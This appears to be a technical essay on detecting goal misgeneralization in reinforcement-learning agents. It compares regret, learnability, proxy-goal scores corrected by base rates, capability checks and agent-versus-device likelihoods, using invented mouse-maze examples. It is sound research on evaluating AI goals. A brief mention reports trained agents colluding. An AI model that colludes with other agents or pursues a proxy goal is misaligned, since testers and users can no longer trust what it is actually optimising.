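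Estimating regret from the agent's own best attempt could be even worse for a tester who studies a finished policy. For example, two mice might each get ten runs in the same solvable maze. The first often gets lost and reaches the cheese in four runs, so its best return is 1, its average is 0.4 and its estimated regret is 0.6. The second runs to the empty corner every time. Its best and average returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. The more consistently an agent pursues the wrong goal, the less its own attempts show about the return it could have earned, so the estimate gives higher scores to erratic failures. This bias was probably weaker in the training experiments because the records also included runs from before the agent had settled on a goal.

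The standard estimates of regret have related problems. Two of the most common use the agent's value function, a learned prediction of how much reward it will still collect from its current position. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts this prediction from the best return so far, and positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues tested both on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task in *No Regrets* (2024). MaxMC was slightly correlated with the agent's success rate, and neither estimate reliably identified the levels that the agent could solve only sometimes.

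In the same task, a score that Rutherford and colleagues called perfect regret, the agent's failure rate on levels they knew to be solvable, did well. The same score did poorly when they included unsolvable levels. This suggests that poor estimates of regret were the main problem in this task, and that checking solvability is a large part of measuring regret.

A tester has other ways to estimate the best return:

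- Train a second agent and use its return. Dennis and colleagues did this, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agents in their set-up learned to collude.
- Train a fresh policy on each level until it stops improving. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this, and notes that it is expensive when training takes many steps. A tester who needs to score a few hundred levels might still be able to afford it.

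### Newer scores and what they reward

Rutherford and colleagues proposed replacing regret with learnability, which is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Agents they trained on levels with high learnability were more robust than agents trained with the usual regret estimates. Others have since used the score, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses it to choose levels. *PACE* (2026) moves further from regret and scores a level by how much a trial update on it would change the policy's parameters.

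These scores are meant for training, where a level that the agent never solves may teach it nothing. Learnability is a poor choice for finding wrong goals. The lost mouse that succeeds in four runs out of ten scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the maximum, while the mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0.

Choosing training levels by learnability can also work poorly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. In a few of the randomly generated mazes, the door blocks the only way to the goal, so the agent has to fetch the key first. Learnability did poorly on this task, and PLR with MaxMC or PVL did extremely poorly. Mead and colleagues blame the estimates for missing the hardest levels, since PVL is high only when the agent does better than predicted and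 MaxMC needs at least one good run to detect regret.

Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), instead measures how much predicted return the agent passes up. Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, and the agent walks to a spot where the prediction is 0.8 and then wanders off. If the predictions are accurate and the maze behaves predictably, a better policy could have collected at least 0.8, so the agent's regret from the start is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. MNA averages comparisons of this kind along the agent's path. PLR did best with this score in the maze with the key, but still did worse than a new method that builds each maze as the agent explores it.

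MNA might help to separate the two failures. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, a mouse's value function may have learned to predict a reward near the corner. Its prediction would then rise as it approached an empty corner, and the missing reward would produce a high score. A mouse that was lost from the start might never expect much reward, and would score low. This is conjecture, since Mead and colleagues used MNA only to choose training levels. MNA also wouldn't separate the failures cleanly, because a mouse that made a mistake one step from the cheese would score high too.

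An over-optimistic value function can give unsolvable levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That rule also discards the maze where the mouse runs to the corner every time, so a tester would have to replace it with an independent check of whether the level is solvable.

### Why regret suits training better than testing

In training, a level with high regret is usually worth keeping, whatever caused the regret. If the mouse got lost, practising there improves its navigation, and if it was heading for the corner, the lack of reward trains it to go to the cheese instead. The developers don't need to know which happened, but a tester checking whether an agent has learned the wrong goal does, and a list of high-regret levels doesn't include that information.

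Scoring by regret, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, an advantage that is hard to replace. A mouse that had learned to seek long corridors would show high regret in the right mazes, just as a corner-seeking mouse does. But the method assumes that the reward for the intended goal is reliable in unusual levels, where, as the researchers acknowledge, reward functions may be wrong. If the designers had carelessly rewarded reaching the corner as much as reaching the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse would have little regret and the search would miss it.

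One recent way of estimating regret may help show why a model failed. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write its own training environments, each with a hint such as a partial solution, and estimated regret as the model's reward with the hint minus its reward without it. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it, the estimated regret is 0.6, and the model probably lacked some knowledge or skill that the hint supplied. If it fails equally often with the hint, it may have been pursuing something else, but the hint may also have been useless or the task impossible. A hint could also change the model's goal by making the task clearer. Liu and colleagues designed the measure for training and did not use it to diagnose failures.

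Ruling out incompetence in the minimax-regret paper's mazes required measuring something other than regret. The paper checked that agents still earned high returns in non-distinguishing levels, then scored them in distinguishing levels with a reward for the proxy goal, such as 1 for reaching the corner. Where the return on the intended goal was low, the return on the proxy goal was high. In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is difficult to write as a single reward, so the paper used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. In every case, the wrong goal had to be specified before the tests could confirm that the agent was pursuing it.

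## How can a search reward success at a named wrong goal?

A reward for the proxy goal can be used to check agents after training, and a search can also use it to decide which levels to keep. The tester writes a candidate goal, such as "reach the corner", in a form that a program can score. The fitness function then favours levels where the agent achieves that goal and falls short on the intended one. We assume for now that the tester already suspects the agent is pursuing the corner.

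### Building the score

The example is again the mouse that earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nearly always found it in the top-left corner during training. The numbers are invented, and they ignore discounting, so the best achievable return is 1 wherever the mouse can get to the cheese. Consider five mazes:

- A: Walls seal off the cheese. The mouse wanders, and ends up in the corner in one run out of ten.
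- B: The mouse gets stuck near its starting point in every run.
- C: The cheese is far from the corner. The mouse goes to the corner in nine runs out of ten.
- D: The cheese is in the corner, and the mouse almost always collects it.
- E: The mouse starts right beside the corner, with the cheese elsewhere. It jitters on the spot and bumps into the corner in every run.

In the table, V is the mouse's average return and V* is the best achievable return. P is the share of runs in which the mouse reaches the corner. The base rate, b, is the share in which a policy indifferent to the corner would reach it by accident. In maze E, b is high because almost any movement leads into the corner.

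| Level | V | V* | P | b | 1 − V | V* − V | P(V* − V) | (P − b)(V* − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.765 |
| D | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A search for low return, 1 − V, ranks A, B and E equal first, ahead of C. Regret, V* − V, removes A, but B and E still rank above C. Multiplying regret by P removes B, where the mouse never reaches the corner, and puts E first. Only the last column, which subtracts the base rate, puts C first. The subtraction cuts E from 1 to 0.10, because a mouse with no interest in the corner would have reached it nearly as often.

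The search should set each negative factor to zero before multiplying. In maze B, P − b is −0.05, which becomes 0. Estimated regret can also be negative, as it was on average for the football policy TiZero on random starting positions. Without this step, a P − b of −0.5 and an estimated regret of −0.4 would multiply to +0.2, and the search would keep a level where the agent avoided the corner and did better than the estimated best.

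Adding the two factors instead of multiplying them would also put C first, but by a smaller margin. C would score 0.85 + 0.9 = 1.75, while B would score 1 from its regret alone and D 0.95, mostly from reaching the corner. In a part of the search space without a level like C, the search would fill up with levels like B and D. The product is high only if the mouse both reaches the corner more often than chance and loses return.

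The product works best when both factors have the same scale. The sphere agent from the three-dimensional world lost points at every wrong sphere, so its regret could be large. Suppose it followed the anti-expert only slightly more often than chance in one level, with P − b = 0.1 and a regret of 10. That level would score 1.0, while a level with P − b = 0.9 and a regret of 1 would score only 0.9. Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns in the level keeps it between 0 and 1.

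### How Langosco and colleagues counted CoinRun outcomes

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, though to describe agents and not to search for levels. They trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin lay at a random spot during training, and counted two outcomes for each agent:

- Capability failure: the agent died or got stuck, so it reached neither the coin nor the end of the level.
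- Goal misgeneralization: the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

They counted capability failures in the agents' training environments, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization in test levels with randomly placed coins. The first count therefore measures how reliably the agent plays under familiar conditions. Neither count includes deaths in the test levels, so the two figures don't show how many of the failures there came from dying and how many from ignoring the coin.

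Because an agent can also collect coins by luck, the researchers worked out how often a player would pick up an invisible coin. This gave them a baseline for an agent that ignores the coin. Even the agent that had only seen the coin at the end showed less goal misgeneralization than this baseline.

Suppose a player who can't see the coin would finish without it in 70 runs out of 100, and the agent does so in 60. The agent might be collecting some coins on purpose, or it might be dying more often before the end, which also lowers the count. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins, but they trained their agent with a different algorithm and network, so the results need not conflict.

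The base rate in the maze table shows how often an agent without the proxy goal would reach the corner, and the score measures how far the mouse exceeds that rate. The invisible coin shows how well an agent with no interest in the intended goal would do, though a real agent can do worse. With both, a tester can see roughly where an agent lies between indifference to the proxy goal and indifference to the intended one.

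Randomly placing 2% of the coins helped, and larger shares helped more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out that Langosco and colleagues did not try shares between 0 and 2%, so the smallest share that would have helped is unknown. The agents trained at these different shares would be a good test of any candidate-goal score. A search that uses "reach the end" as the candidate should find high-scoring levels easily for the agent trained without random coins, and much less easily for the others.

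They counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end in that same run. This also avoids a weakness in the maze table's score, which multiplies averages over all runs. Suppose a mouse visits the corner and then goes back for the cheese in five runs, and gets stuck at the start in the other five. P and V are both 0.5, so with a base rate of 0.05 the score is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, although the mouse got the cheese in every run in which it reached the corner. A search should therefore calculate success and regret for each run, average their product, and subtract the same average for an indifferent policy.

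### Choosing the base rate

The simplest indifferent policy moves at random. Shah and colleagues used one in an environment they call Monster Gridworld, where the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it. The agent can pick up shields, and a collision between a monster and a shielded agent destroys both the monster and the shield. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the trained agents often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless, but this agent kept collecting them and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes.

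Here "collect shields" is the candidate goal. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as the random agent, so their success above the base rate was close to zero. The agent trained on short episodes picked up more shields but still ate some apples, so Shah and colleagues place it between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields.

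A random policy sets the base rate b too low when pursuing the intended goal also achieves part of the proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, a mouse that wants only chests still has to pick up keys. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, P is the share of keys collected, and regret is the share of chests left unopened. A mouse picks up three keys and gets stuck before it reaches a chest. If a random policy picks up one key, the mouse scores (0.3 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.2 for hoarding keys, although a good player needs three keys to open the chests. With a competent chest-seeker as the reference, b is at least 0.3 and the score is 0. A mouse that collects nine keys and opens one chest still scores (0.9 − 0.3) × 2/3 = 0.4. The minimax-regret paper similarly treats carrying more than three keys as a sign of hoarding.

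A tester can therefore run several reference policies in each level and use the highest success rate among them as b. If the wrong goal is the corner, these policies might include a random walker, a planner that takes the shortest path to the cheese, and a policy that always tries to move up or left. The up-or-left policy reaches the corner whenever nothing is in the way, so the search will tend to keep mazes where the route to the corner needs a detour. Reaching the corner in those mazes is better evidence that the mouse has it as a goal than drifting in that direction would be.

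The tester should exclude levels that can't provide evidence for or against a candidate. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The researchers left out cases where the only way to the gem led through the line, because even an agent pursuing the gem would touch the line first.

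Rescaling success so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect pursuit can be misleading. Shah and colleagues did this for an agent rewarded for chopping down trees, in a world where trees grow back faster the more of them are left. They scored the agent's "affinity" for trees so that 0 roughly matched a random policy and 1 a greedy one. When the agent first became good at chopping, it had a clear affinity for trees even with only one to three left, and in most copies of the world it cut down every tree. Much later in training, its affinity stayed near zero unless about seven or more were left.

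Rescaling suits that purpose, following one agent in a fixed setting, but it makes a poor fitness function. Dividing P − b by 1 − b gives maze E a success of 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 and a score of 1. Maze C gets 0.85 / 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.81, so the jittering mouse in maze E comes first again. Perfect success shows little when an indifferent policy nearly always succeeds, and plain subtraction keeps the score low in that case.

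### Could the agent have done what the designers wanted?

A high score doesn't show that the mouse was able to reach the cheese. The route might include a narrow zigzag that it had never learned to get through, like the high ledge in the hypothetical CoinRun level. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, but the score would be the same, so a tester needs to check separately whether the mouse can reach the cheese.

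One check is to run the agent in a matched level that differs only in where the intended goal lies. If the mouse collects the cheese after the tester moves the cheese to the corner of maze C, the mouse can cope with these walls and this starting point, and it still responds normally when the cheese is where training led the mouse to expect it. If the mouse still fails, something about the maze itself confuses it.

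A single matched level doesn't show whether the mouse can get anywhere except the corner. The minimax-regret experiments used 122 cheese positions, and the researchers coloured each square of the maze by the mouse's average return with the cheese there. The pattern of colours could help distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. A mouse that only wants the corner should do well when the cheese is in the corner or on its route there, and badly elsewhere. A poor navigator's return should be high when the cheese is near the starting point and fall with distance. A low-return square surrounded by high-return ones suggests a gap in skill, since a mouse that reaches the cheese on neighbouring squares is evidently pursuing it.

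The tester can also move the mouse's starting point. Langosco and colleagues describe a policy that has memorised the route from one starting point to one goal and moves at random everywhere else. In their simulation, if the policy stumbles on the route, it follows it to the end. Such a policy can score well for "reach the corner" in a maze where many paths cross the memorised route. It should fail in most mazes when the starting point is far from the route, whereas a mouse that seeks the corner should still get there.

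The remaining check applies the criterion of Shah and colleagues directly, by tuning the agent briefly to see whether it can do the intended task. They illustrate the criterion with a program that books flights for a user. It ranks flights by weighting cost, number of stops and whether any flight is at night, and they assume that quick tuning means changing these three weights. Under that assumption, the program can choose the most expensive flight, because one setting of the weights does that, but it can't choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because that would need a feature it doesn't have.

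Alice prefers cheap daytime flights without stops, but the program has learned weights that favor expensive night flights, because those weights also fit her past bookings. Tuning could give it the right weights, so the mistake is in its goal, not its capability.

For the mouse, a tester would copy the policy and briefly train the copy on mazes with the cheese in random places. This training should exclude maze C, because the copy could memorise the way to the cheese there. The agents in Cheese in the Corner had about 200 million steps of training. If the copy reaches the cheese in maze C after 2 million steps, and a new agent needs 50 million, the skill was probably there already. If the copy needs 40 million, the mouse was not capable in the relevant sense. The definition sets no threshold for "quickly", so a result of 15 million would be hard to classify.

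The checks rule out different explanations:

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract return from the best achievable | The level is impossible | Breakdown, or pursuit of a wrong goal |
| Multiply by success at the candidate goal | The agent got stuck or wandered off | It reached the candidate goal by accident |
| Subtract the base rate | Accident, as far as the reference policies capture it | It lacked the skill to achieve the intended goal |
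| Move the intended goal | The layout alone confused the agent | It can reach only the places it knows from training |
| Move the starting point | The agent memorised one route | It lacks some skill that only the intended goal requires |
| Tune briefly | The skill was missing | Tuning taught the skill quickly |

When to use each check depends on how much computation it takes. If the tester gives each maze 10 runs with the agent, 10 in a matched level and 10 with each of three reference policies, that makes 50 runs of at most 128 steps, or at most 6,400 steps per maze. A search through 10,000 mazes then needs at most 64 million steps, about a third of the training budget. Tuning a fresh copy of the agent for 2 million steps in every maze would take 20 billion steps.

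The tester can also use one tuned copy for every maze, instead of tuning a new one each time, and replace V* in the score with that copy's return. Regret then measures how much better the mouse would have done with its existing skills and a little training towards the intended goal. If the cheese lies beyond a zigzag that the tuned copy can't get through either, the regret is zero and the search discards the maze. As before, the weakness is that the copy may have learned new skills during tuning. It also makes sense to keep an exact solver for comparison, because the copy may miss the cheese in mazes where the original mouse had the skill to reach it.

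### One row for each candidate goal

A tester who suspects several wrong goals can give each its own row in a quality-diversity grid, the kind of map that MAP-Elites fills. The columns can describe a feature of the maze, such as the distance from the mouse's starting point to the cheese. Each cell holds the maze that gives the strongest evidence for one candidate goal at one distance. The search works like MAP-Elites, but with a different fitness function for each row. For each new maze, it calculates the mouse's regret once and its success above the base rate for every candidate goal, so the same maze can fill cells in several rows. When the search budget runs out, the tester runs the capability checks that take more computation on the mazes left in the grid.

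Adding a row takes little work if a program can judge success from the recorded runs, as it can for "reach the corner" or "keep to the outer wall".

An empty or low-scoring row is weak evidence that the agent lacks that row's goal, because the search may have missed the levels that would show it. The grid also omits any goal that nobody wrote a row for.

Two rows can fill with the same levels when their goals call for the same behaviour. In CoinRun, an agent would pass the coin and reach the wall whether its goal was "move right" or "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so a tester who relied on those predictions would have wrongly concluded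 that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

A search could do the same automatically by treating rival goals as reference policies. For the row "move right", the references would include a policy that goes to the wall and stays there. That policy does as well as the agent in an ordinary level, so the score is close to zero, but it falls behind once the wall is permeable. The search would then favour levels where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, as long as it can edit the feature that separates them. It could not have found the permeable wall if its edits only moved coins and enemies.

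At the start, most cells would contain levels that score zero, so the search would have little to improve on. Mazouni and colleagues describe the same difficulty in searching for crashes, where a test that ends without a fault doesn't show how close it came to causing one. They consider rewarding new behaviour instead of bad behaviour. For a candidate goal such as reaching the corner, the tester could also measure the share of the distance to the corner that the mouse covers, instead of whether it gets there. The tester would have to score the reference policies the same way, since a random walker will often cover some of that distance.

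### How a search could exploit the score

A search will also exploit errors in the score. For example, a maze might have a single winding corridor, 40 squares long, from the starting point to the corner, with the cheese in a small alcove off to one side. A mouse that just keeps moving forward will pass the alcove and end in the corner every time. A random walker will almost never get there, because half its moves hit a wall and it needs more than 3,000 moves on average, while a run lasts 128. The maze scores close to 1, higher than C, even though the mouse may not be seeking the corner.

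Adding a reference policy that walks forward until it has to turn would cut the score to about zero. The search might then find another layout that leads the mouse to the corner but none of the reference policies. The tester will probably need several rounds of inspecting the top levels, working out what they have in common, and adding a reference policy that exploits it. The base rate accounts only for the innocent explanations the tester has included.

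Chance can also produce false high scores, as it probably did in the football search. Suppose the search estimates the base rate from four runs of the reference policy. In a maze like E, where the true rate is 0.9, the policy has a 0.37% chance of reaching the corner in at most one of the four runs. When that happens, the estimated base rate is at most 0.25 and the score is at least 0.75, about as high as C's. Among 10,000 such mazes, about 37 would get a false high score, and the search would keep them. Scoring each of these again, using only four new runs, would leave a false high score in about one such search out of seven.

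The rule for replacing an occupant can also help. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for situations in which robots fail when controlled by policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A new situation has to beat its cell's threshold, which rises gradually as the search finds more situations with a high failure rate, instead of jumping to the highest rate so far. A single lucky result therefore has less influence on where the search looks next. The winners would still need to be re-run, because the gradual threshold doesn't correct the lucky score itself.

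Errors in the best achievable return can inflate the score in a similar way. If a solver overlooks a locked door between the mouse and the cheese, it computes V* as 1 instead of 0. The mouse gets no return, so its regret appears to be 1, and if it goes to the corner, the maze scores high even though no agent could have reached the cheese. The search would then collect mazes with such doors. The tuned copy guards against this particular error because it can't get through the door either.

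The candidate goal can also be defined too loosely. If "reach the corner" means coming within three squares of it, the search may settle on mazes where the cheese lies just outside that area and the mouse heads for the cheese but fails on the final approach. The mouse would then appear to succeed at the candidate goal and fail at the intended one. A reference policy that seeks the cheese would pass through the same area and raise the base rate, which is another reason to include one.

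### Has anyone built such a search?

No published search appears to use success at a candidate goal, corrected for a base rate and multiplied by regret, as its fitness function. The design combines parts that researchers have used separately. Regret, the proxy-goal score and the matched mazes all come from the minimax-regret paper. The base-rate correction has precedents in the invisible coin and in the comparisons with random agents, and the tuning criterion comes from Shah and colleagues. No one has tested whether the combination works, and the maze table shows only that it ranks five invented levels sensibly.

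Like most searches for failures, the vision-language-action search uses the failure rate as its fitness. It sorts situations by the policy's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the network's internal response, so it can find failures across different internal states without anyone naming a goal. Those states may not correspond to different causes of failure.

The closest work is *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), which searches for scenarios where a person and a robot fail at a task they control together. The robot has to infer which goal the person is pursuing. The fitness rewards poor performance by the team, and one descriptor is the highest probability the robot assigned to a wrong goal. The grid therefore contains both failures where the robot favored the wrong goal and failures where it inferred the right one.

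This comes close to sorting failures by cause, but it depends on a robot that calculates a probability for each possible goal. The neural network that controls the mouse doesn't provide these probabilities, so a tester has to judge its goal from its behaviour and correct for accidental visits to the corner. The robot's error is also a mistaken belief about what the person wants, which differs from having learned to pursue a different goal.

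The scenario search suggests another way to arrange the maze grid. A tester could use P − b as the descriptor and regret as the fitness, instead of multiplying success at the candidate goal by regret. Mazes B and E, with P − b at or near zero, would compete for one cell, and maze C, at 0.85, would occupy another. The search would then keep both the worst breakdowns and the clearest cases of corner-seeking. The tester could apply the capability checks to both groups without relying on a single score to rank the levels correctly.

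## How does comparing agent and device explanations work?

A tester who scores success at candidate goals has to write down each wrong goal separately. A more general approach is to ask whether any goal from a large set explains the policy's behaviour better than a simple rule would. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate an answer. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical makeup and predicting it by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because it doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path. A go-playing network is well explained by a desire to win, since the alternative is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

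Orseau and colleagues turned the two ways of predicting into statistical models of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did in one run. Under the device explanation, the system follows a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. Under the agent explanation, it chooses actions to maximise some reward function.

### Averaging over goals and rules

Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule is the right one, so each explanation averages over many. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, who adopted the method, the two averages, called mixtures, are:

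p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here τ is the trajectory, R is a possible reward function and d is a possible device. The η terms are priors, the weights the tester gives each goal or rule before seeing any behaviour. If the tester considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

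Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. With four possible moves and one best move at each step, a run of ten best moves has a probability of 1/11. If only eight of the ten are best, the probability is 1/4,455. Random movement would produce any particular sequence of ten moves with a probability of about one in a million, so a goal can explain a run much better than random movement does, even when the agent makes mistakes.

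The devices move through a grid of squares. A device's only inputs are the kind of square in front of it and the direction of its last move, which give 24 possible situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, but devices can make mistakes. If a device meets the same situation ten times and makes the same move each time, the device mixture gives that sequence a probability of 1/286.

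The set of possible goals can change which explanation is more probable. In an invented example, a mouse walks ten steps down a straight corridor and stops at the dead end. The device explanation gives this run a probability of 1/286. If the tester allows four possible goals, one of them at the dead end, the agent explanation gives it about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, so the agent explanation is more than six times as probable. If any of 300 squares could be the goal, the agent explanation gives the run about 1/3,200, and the device explanation is 11 times as probable.

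Orseau and colleagues discuss more principled priors, such as giving each device a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest computer program. But a program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the planning in an agent explanation isn't penalised. To correct for this, they suggest penalising each goal by twice its description length. They call the resulting probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame.

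### What the method made of simple behaviour

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons as the only possible goals, and calculated both mixtures. The table gives negative natural logarithms, so smaller numbers mean better explanations. A gap of 1 means one explanation is 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 3 means it is 20 times as probable.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
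|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The comparison favors the device explanation for the circling and the wall-following, and the agent explanation for both runs that reach a balloon. The random run is close to a tie, with a probability of 0.92 for the device explanation.

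In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The agent explanation scored 92.14 with a single fixed goal, worse than the device explanation's 64.49. When it allowed occasional changes of goal, it scored 30.30, much better than the device explanation.

### The formal definition and its test

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on these mixtures. The definition still requires low reward, and it counts a policy as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over the trajectories the policy produces in the test environment. They mention a popular model in which the probability of a trajectory given a goal grows exponentially with the trajectory's reward. They also consider estimating this probability by training an agent on each reward function and recording its trajectories, but they call this intractable.

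For the test of the definition, they used the error-prone agents of Orseau and colleagues in a 20-by-20 grid. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. The researchers didn't train any policies for this test. They fixed one start and one goal, then scripted four types of trajectory, each beginning at a random square:

- In-distribution: the goal is in its usual place, and the trajectory takes the shortest path to it.
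- Goal misgeneralization: the goal has moved, but the trajectory takes the shortest path to the old place.
- Capability failure: the goal is in its usual place, and the trajectory imitates the policy with one memorised route, moving at random for 50 steps unless it stumbles on that route.
- Robust: the goal has moved, and the trajectory takes the shortest path to the new place.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of agent |
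|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies all four trajectories as intended. For the misgeneralizing trajectory, the gap is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, which makes the agent explanation about eight million times as probable as the device explanation, a ratio too large for any reasonable prior to reverse.

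The agent and device explanations are much closer for the capability failure. The rounded figures give a probability of 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047, for an agent. The printed value of 0.0674 implies a gap of 2.6 instead of 3, which rounding could explain. At the printed value, a tester who thought beforehand that agents were 14 times as common as devices would find the two explanations about equally likely.

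With a figure of 69, the device mixture at best matched pure chance, since fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 69.3. Here the label "device" means that neither a goal nor a rule explained the run. The verdict is still useful because a tester wants to discard such runs, but it rests on a small difference between two explanations that both fit poorly.

The test is also easy, because three of the trajectories are perfect shortest paths and the other is mostly random movement. It doesn't include a mouse that wants the cheese but navigates badly, or one that reaches the old goal only half the time. The robust and the misgeneralizing trajectories get the same probability of being an agent, so the definition relies on the low reward to tell them apart.

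### The log ratio as a fitness function

An automated search could use the definition directly. For each run of the policy in a level, it would calculate

max(0, log p_agt(τ) − log p_dev(τ)) × regret

and average the result over runs. With regret between 0 and 1, the misgeneralizing trajectory would score up to 15.9. The capability failure scores 0 because its log ratio is −3, and the other two score 0 because they have no regret.

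The cut-off at 0 should apply to each run, because the definition requires the agent explanation to do better "on average" but doesn't specify which average. If the tester averages the log ratios, a policy that wanders in eight runs out of ten and heads for the wrong square in two scores (8 × −3 + 2 × 15.9) / 10 = 0.78, which counts as goal-directed. The per-run score is 3.2, well below the 15.9 of a policy that heads for the wrong square every time.

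The main advantage is that the tester no longer has to guess which wrong goal the agent is pursuing. The set of candidate goals only has to include it, and a set such as "every square" takes one line to write. The calculation also gives each goal a probability proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), so the search could use the most probable goal as its descriptor and keep the best level for each goal. A tester who had never thought of the top-left corner would then find mazes in which the mouse runs there.

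The log ratio also partly serves the same purpose as the base rate. In the maze where the mouse starts right beside the corner, it gets there in one step. The device explanation gives that step a probability of 1/4, and the agent explanation, averaged over 300 squares, gives it about 1/6. The score is therefore 0, and calculating it doesn't require any reference policies.

Orseau and colleagues anticipated part of this by suggesting that their method could help to design environments that maximise "agenthood", although their purpose was to build better agents. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and the related paper *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses environments in which a human expert's behaviour reveals more about the expert's reward function. Searching for wrong goals is easier in one respect, since running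 a trained policy in another maze takes far less effort than getting another demonstration from a person.

### What the search could exploit

The log ratio measures how much evidence a run gives for a goal, and longer runs give more. In the balloon experiments, the clumsy 66-step route had a log ratio of 11.49 and the direct route 6.85. A search that maximises the log ratio would therefore favour large mazes with distant corners, even if the mouse reaches them clumsily. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note the same tendency in their own measure, which can be higher for larger decision problems. Capping the log ratio at, say, 5 (about 150 to 1) would remove most of the incentive to lengthen runs, because that is enough evidence to treat a run as purposeful.

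Corridors are a more serious weakness, as they were for the candidate-goal score. Suppose a zigzag corridor with eight stretches of four squares leads the mouse to the corner in 32 steps. All 32 moves are optimal under the agent explanation, which gives the run a probability of about 1/33 × 1/300, or 1 in 9,900. The device mixture spreads its weight over every possible move in each of the corridor's four situations, and gives the run about 1 in 250 million. The log ratio is about 10 in favor of the agent explanation, although the mouse never had a choice of route.

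The tester could add a device that keeps going and turns only where the corridor turns. With a prior weight of 1/100, this device alone would give the run a probability of 1 in 3,300, making the device explanation more probable than the agent explanation. One such addition would probably not be enough, as with the reference policies. Counting only the moves made at junctions might be a better general remedy, since only those moves show a preference.

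A mouse that has broken down can still look purposeful. If it pushes against the same wall for 50 steps, the device explanation gives the run a probability of about 1 in 23,000. "Be on this square" is one of the 300 goals, and if reward continues for as long as the mouse stays there, pushing against the wall is a best move every time. The agent explanation then gives the run a slightly higher probability, about 1 in 15,000, so the search would rank this level low but not discard it. The general problem is that some goal can be fitted to any behaviour.

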